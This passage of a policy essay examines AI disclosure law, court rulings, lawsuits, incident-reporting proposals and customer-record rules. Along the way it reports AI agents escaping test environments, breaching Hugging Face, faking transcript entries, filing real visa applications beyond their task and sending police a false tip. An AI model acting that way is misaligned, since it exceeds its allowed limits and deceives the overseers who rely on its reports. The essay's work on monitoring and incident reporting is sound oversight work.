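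Two later rulings from the same court are better for California. In 2025 it upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices. The state can publish the reports, but releases trade secrets only if it considers this in the public interest, according to PYMNTS. On 9 November 2026, the court decided a challenge to two California climate laws and made a distinction that AI legislators will need to study. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), California can probably make large companies report the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It probably can't make them report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of how climate change threatens their business.

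The court reasoned that a company can measure its own emissions, though it would have to get suppliers' figures from them or rely on industry averages. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk assessments required predictions about future laws and lawsuits, and judgements about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat on the *X Corp.* panel, would have blocked the emissions reports too. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, he thought that a fact does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

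The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal nine days later. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited the drug-price and climate rulings. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers still had to comply with the law. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so a win for California would not decide the whole case.

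The Supreme Court could also change the rules. The drug industry has asked it to hear the Oregon case, and in June the justices asked the federal government for its view (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). xAI filed a brief supporting the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposes the Oregon law, praised xAI's warning that states could otherwise demand any information they thought consumers might find interesting.

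### Test results, risk judgements and customer lists

If the climate ruling stands, a law that makes a developer publish test results should be easier to defend than one that makes it publish its opinion of the danger. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of certain test runs is a fact about the company's own product, while a statement that the risk is low is a prediction. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so a developer could compare them with the climate assessments that the court rejected. California could answer that the developer chooses its own method and describes its own product, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. Those are good arguments, but nobody has tested them in court.

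A developer's sales, including who bought and at what price, are facts about its own business, but how customers used the model is closer to information about a supplier's emissions, because the developer would often have to ask or guess. Trade-secret law also gives a developer a stronger objection to disclosing its customer list than xAI has to publishing a vague summary of its datasets, since courts often protect customer lists that companies have kept private. The objection is weak when the customer is a public agency that has already published the contract.

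A confidential report to a regulator avoids much of this trouble. A trade secret remains protected if the official keeps it secret, so the company has little or no loss to claim compensation for. The state can also ask for detail that would be dangerous to publish. Companies routinely send tax returns and accident reports to the government, and judges seldom see a free-speech problem in it. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest in training data, and both he and Sokhansanj expect laws to be safer in court if they let companies withhold trade secrets from the public. However, outsiders must trust the regulator to read the report.

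A demand for records can still be unlawful when the state promises to keep them confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names private, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms online and rarely used them to start investigations. Buying software is much less sensitive than supporting a cause, though a campaign group might consider its use of Claude sensitive. A state that wanted every customer's name would need to show how it planned to use them.

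The Court has also limited on-the-spot demands for records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers without giving the owners a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels did not challenge their duty to keep the registers. A duty to keep AI records could likewise be much less controversial than a power to inspect them on demand.

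### What lawsuits have brought out

People who sue a developer can get records that no disclosure law covers. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. In discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other. Most of these documents stay under a protective order, as the opioid data did at first. But lawyers attach some of them to motions, and outsiders can ask a judge to unseal those.

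*The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI shows how much a court can require before trial. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The newspaper wanted to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected strongly, citing its users' privacy, and stored the conversations separately. Its duty to keep saving new ones ended that September.

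In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that identified the users. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. If so, up to 2,000 could still have been relevant, and finding them would require a search. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The newspapers' lawyers and experts could study the logs, but the protective order allowed the logs to be used only in the litigation, so reporters could not use them for stories and the public learned almost nothing about what they contained.

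Much more came out of a suit that book authors brought against Anthropic in August 2024 over a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The evidence showed that Anthropic had also downloaded at least seven million copies from two larger pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Judge William Alsup described the downloads in a public ruling in June 2025. He held that training on books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, and the trial planned for December never took place.

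In January 2026, after the settlement, the court unsealed more than 4,000 pages. Drawing on them, *The Washington Post* reported that Anthropic had secretly planned to buy and scan enormous numbers of printed books, destroying them in the process. These papers contained far more information about a developer's training data than an AB 2013 summary does. They became public because lawyers had filed them with the court. In the Ninth Circuit, a company generally needs compelling reasons to keep such papers sealed if they bear closely on the merits of a case. Evidence that the two sides exchanged but never filed usually stays private after a settlement. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, subject to any other legal duty to preserve them.

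Because the authors had sued on behalf of a large class, a judge had to approve the settlement and its main terms were public. People who sue only for themselves can settle privately. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed, on undisclosed terms, to settle lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including a teenager's suicide. The families had already put some of the conversations in their public complaints, but when a case settles before trial, lawyers do not present the company's internal papers to a jury or cross-examine its executives in open court.

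The plaintiffs in both copyright suits knew enough to start without a leak from inside the developer, because ChatGPT could reproduce news articles and the smaller book collection was already notorious. But someone harmed by a break-in or an airstrike may not know that a model was involved, and even a plaintiff who does know needs a legal claim and a lot of money. OpenAI's consumer terms also send most American users' disputes to private arbitration, where there is no public court file. As the victim of a break-in, Hugging Face would be better placed than almost anyone else to sue for the test transcripts, while Bonta can seek OpenAI's records by subpoena without waiting for Hugging Face to sue.

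## What a duty to keep and disclose records would require

Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks in mid-November 2026. In the same week, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released an expert panel's recommendations for much stricter rules on AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose what it knew, but usually only after somebody has suffered harm and traced it. A standing duty to keep and report records should work earlier. Most people designing such a duty agree that it has to cover unreleased models, but they disagree about which events to report, how quickly, and who should check.

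### Which events to report

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on how much an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest covering unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and failures of safety or security measures. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody got hurt. They also want an agency to be able to revise the list, because some kinds of event become less informative once everyone understands them.

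This aims at the right thing, but a company's lawyers can't easily predict what would surprise a regulator. OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53, which covers only conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its secrets, is easier to apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls this definition narrow, and it would probably miss an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. It apparently broke through no security and exposed no secrets.

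Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the episode looks much like what federal agencies now call a control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if the agent affects no one outside the company. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

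This is the best available trigger because a developer knows what limits it set. It doesn't have to decide whether an agent meant to deceive anyone or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. Its weak point is the word "significant", and the agencies have left severity scores for future work.

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, proposes compulsory reporting of near-misses in its September brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near-misses as incidents, and mentions insurers among those who could use the data. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. These could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it had a log of the attack but did not know who was running the attacking agent.

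The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would instead require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI said its models had breached Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

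### When the clock starts

California's panel wants critical incidents reported within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time for many events, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face, so that engineers can deal with the problem first. A developer could meet both aims by sending a two-line notice within 48 hours and a full account later, which Arnold and Llerena suggest for cases where a rushed report would interfere with fixing the problem.

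When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company didn't notice for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. If a 48-hour deadline started at discovery, the report would have been due at the end of September. A company that checked its records less often would have even longer. So the law would also have to require developers to monitor test runs as they happen and to search old ones on a schedule.

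Developers can search only the records they kept. GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must preserve. The federal guidance recommends keeping model weights and test environments to the extent an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The TechRadar piece adds that logs should be stored where agents can't reach them and that investigators should treat an agent's own account as an unverified claim. These precautions seem like the minimum, since some of OpenAI's agents had faked entries in their transcripts.

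### Regular reports on unreleased models

Incident reports reveal nothing about a model that hasn't misbehaved yet. Charnock and colleagues drew up questions that developers should answer regularly about the models they use internally, in four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how the models score on a few public tests, and where they are well ahead of the models on sale.
- **Usage:** what work they do, and for how long they run without a human steering them.
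- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors them, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses it forbids, who has access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves worryingly.

If a company can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would have it start with four items: the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, the gap between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. The last is a particularly good choice because it is a single number and would show fairly early if people were becoming less involved. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They would publish a general version and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

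California's panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing figures that show a big shift of computing power towards internal work could push rivals to speed up too. Giving the figures to a regulator instead would avoid most of that risk.

They admit that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because people can compare later claims with the published frameworks. That seems too hopeful, because only METR, which had read the private version, could point out what Anthropic's August report left out.

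California's panel would rely on auditors instead. The state would license them, could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence, and might assign them to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The auditors would have to give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Some of the groundwork exists. Newsom has signed SB 813, on independent verifiers, and AB 1405, on registering auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

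The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* likewise calls for stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports, though it is more accepting of SB 53 as a first step. One of its writers, Tino Cuéllar, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and welcomed the panel's report in that role.

### What might become law

None of the panel's recommendations is binding yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's office has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

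The heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In October, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a way for them to do so.

Several proposals would go further. A June bill would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would add reports of failed safeguards and unsafe self-improvement.

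As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would also override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, now proposes to let more protective state laws stand, but by late November she had not published the text. Without that change, Congress could create a national duty that leaves Californians with less information than California was about to require.

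### Customer records: what banks do

These proposals concentrate on what models do, so a regulator would learn little from them about who buys the models. Know-your-customer rules already require banks to identify their customers. Before an American bank opens an account for a person, it must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the person's identity. For a company, it generally also has to identify anyone who owns 25% or more and someone who runs it. The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

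A bank must also report to FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial-crimes office. It reports cash transactions above $10,000 automatically. If it suspects a crime, usually involving at least $5,000, it has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank from being sued for reporting.

The public can't request these reports either. It saw a large batch only in 2020, after a FinCEN official leaked more than 2,000 of them to BuzzFeed News. The resulting articles showed that big banks kept moving money for customers they had reported themselves. The official went to prison. So even when the law strictly requires reports, the public can depend almost entirely on leaks to find out whether anyone acts on them.

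In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed something similar for cloud companies. An American provider would have had to find out which customers were foreign, verify their identities, and keep details such as their addresses, means of payment and IP addresses for two years after the account closed. It would also have had to make its foreign resellers do the same. The provider would have had 15 days to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Three months earlier, GovAI had published a know-your-customer proposal for computing providers by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim.

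The department had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in 2021. The rule would have covered rented computing power on which customers run their own software, so it would have helped officials find out who was building a powerful model, but not who was using Claude.

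### A customer list or a register of uses

A full customer list would be easy to compile, because suppliers already send invoices. An official reading the list could tell that a ministry had bought a model, but not whether it was for payroll or for choosing targets. Most of the names would be of no public interest, and publishing them would raise trade-secret and free-speech objections that courts take seriously.

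A register of high-risk uses would be much shorter. It would cover only purposes named in law, such as interception, military targeting and policing. Each entry would give the user, the supplier and the general purpose. Its weakness is that it relies on someone declaring the purpose honestly and on any contractor between the supplier and the user passing that declaration on.

A public register and a private customer list would each make up for the other's main fault. If suppliers keep the full list privately and show it to a regulator on request, the regulator can check whether any big military customers are missing from the register. The public needs only the register, and mainly the entries for public bodies.

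### The parts of a complete rule

No proposal covers all of this. Combining them and filling the gaps gives something like the following.

| | Test runs | Internal models | Customers | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company records | Agents' actions and messages, stored out of their reach | Abilities, tasks, safeguards and the tests behind each assessment | Verified identity, any reseller or contractor, product and amount used, but no prompts | User, supplier and declared purpose |
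| How long it keeps this | One year, or five after an incident | Five years | Five years after the account closes | Five years after the use ends |
| What triggers a report | A control incident or serious near-miss | Every 90 days, or a significant change | Signs of serious misuse, or cutting off a customer for breaking terms | Start of the use, then usage totals 30 days after each quarter |
| Who sees it | Regulator in 48 hours, with details by day 15; organisations affected; other developers, without names | Regulator and auditor | Regulator | Regulator; for classified uses, cleared inspectors and congressional committees |
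| What is published, and when | Short account after 30 days | Redacted summary every quarter | Totals every year | Public bodies' entries after 90 days; only a yearly count of classified uses |
| Who checks | Auditor assigned by the state | The same auditor | Auditor, against invoices | Regulator, against the customer list |

The five-year period has precedents in the record-keeping rules for banks and in the EU's Code of Practice, which sets it for incident information. The one-year period for ordinary test logs is a guess at how long problems take to surface, but it would have covered every delay in the 2026 incidents described so far.

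### Three events under the rule

Suppose the rule had been in force throughout, and OpenAI's team recognised the problem on 26 May 2026, the day an agent reached the internet. In Microsoft's case, suppose the Israeli army was already using Azure's AI services on intercepted calls when the war began in October 2023.

| | OpenAI's test agents | The Israeli army on Azure | Claude in Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
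| Regulator or committee | Notice on 28 May 2026, details by 10 June | Steep rise in use, in figures due on 30 April 2024 | Defence committees by 5 January 2026, if their existing 48-hour notice had to list AI systems |
| Others | Developers get an anonymous warning by 10 June | European privacy regulators see the register entry by early January 2024 | Cleared inspectors can ask Palantir and the Pentagon for logs |
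| Public | Short account on 25 June | The same register entry | A yearly count in early 2027, without the raid |
| When the public actually learned | 26 August 2026, from OpenAI | January 2025, from leaked records | February 2026, from unnamed sources |

The rule would have helped most in OpenAI's case. The public account would have appeared 15 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and other developers would have had a reason in June to search their own logs. The rule might not have stopped the attack, because an official would still have had to read the notice and ask whether other agents could get out the same way.

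With Microsoft, the duty to report a breach of terms would have added almost nothing, because the company found its evidence only after the Guardian's article and then announced it publicly. The gain would have come from the register and the usage totals, but it depends on a foreign army describing its purpose honestly, and the ministry could truthfully have written "translation". The rule covers only AI services, so it would not have applied to the archive of recordings, which was ordinary storage. An army that wants to avoid the register can also download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, and run it on its own machines with no supplier to report it.

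Under the rule, the public would have learned nothing it could connect with the Venezuelan raid. Committee members would have known within two days but would have had to keep it secret. That may be the right result for a commando raid, but the press would still have had to rely on unnamed sources.

### Objections

Nobody has a good estimate of the cost. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to come when a company first inventories its internal models. They expect each later report to cost much less, because developers already write system cards and safety assessments. They also relay a suggestion that the depth of each report should depend on how much the risk has changed, so a quarter with little change would need little more than a confirmation. Storing transcripts should be a minor expense for a company with revenue above $500 million. Reading them is harder, and even METR and Redwood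 had to use a model for most of that work.

A more worrying possibility is that companies would test less. To prevent this, Arnold and Llerena want the law to set minimum requirements for risk assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. Hoefer describes a related difficulty, which is that a candid report gives plaintiffs and prosecutors the evidence they want of what engineers knew and when. GovAI suggests trying a safe harbour, meaning some legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. That could work for near-misses if it protected the report but left the underlying logs available to a court. Extending it to a break-in would give companies an easy way to escape liability.

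Identity checks would be intrusive for casual users, so they should apply only above a certain level of use. People would get round this threshold by splitting their traffic among thousands of small accounts, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude. Suppliers would therefore have to add up usage across accounts that share a payment method or behave in a coordinated way, which Anthropic evidently can do already. Neither the identity checks nor the usage totals would require suppliers to keep prompts.

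A central collection of these records would attract thieves, and in 2026 AI agents got into government websites without being told to. The best protection is for suppliers to keep the customer lists and test logs on their own systems and answer specific requests, while the regulator holds only the reports. This makes cheating somewhat easier because a company controls the evidence until someone asks for it, which is a reason to let auditors visit and check that the logs exist.

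The regulator could also receive more reports than it can handle. California's earlier expert group warned in 2025 that agencies might lack the resources to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up one by one. With tens of thousands of AI incidents under review, a small state office couldn't keep up if each one came with a full report. Developers could report serious incidents individually and the rest as quarterly counts, along with the number of test runs, which would also supply the denominator missing from the press reports. The regulator should publish how many reports it received and how many its staff read, so that it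 couldn't neglect them without the public knowing, as the DEA did.
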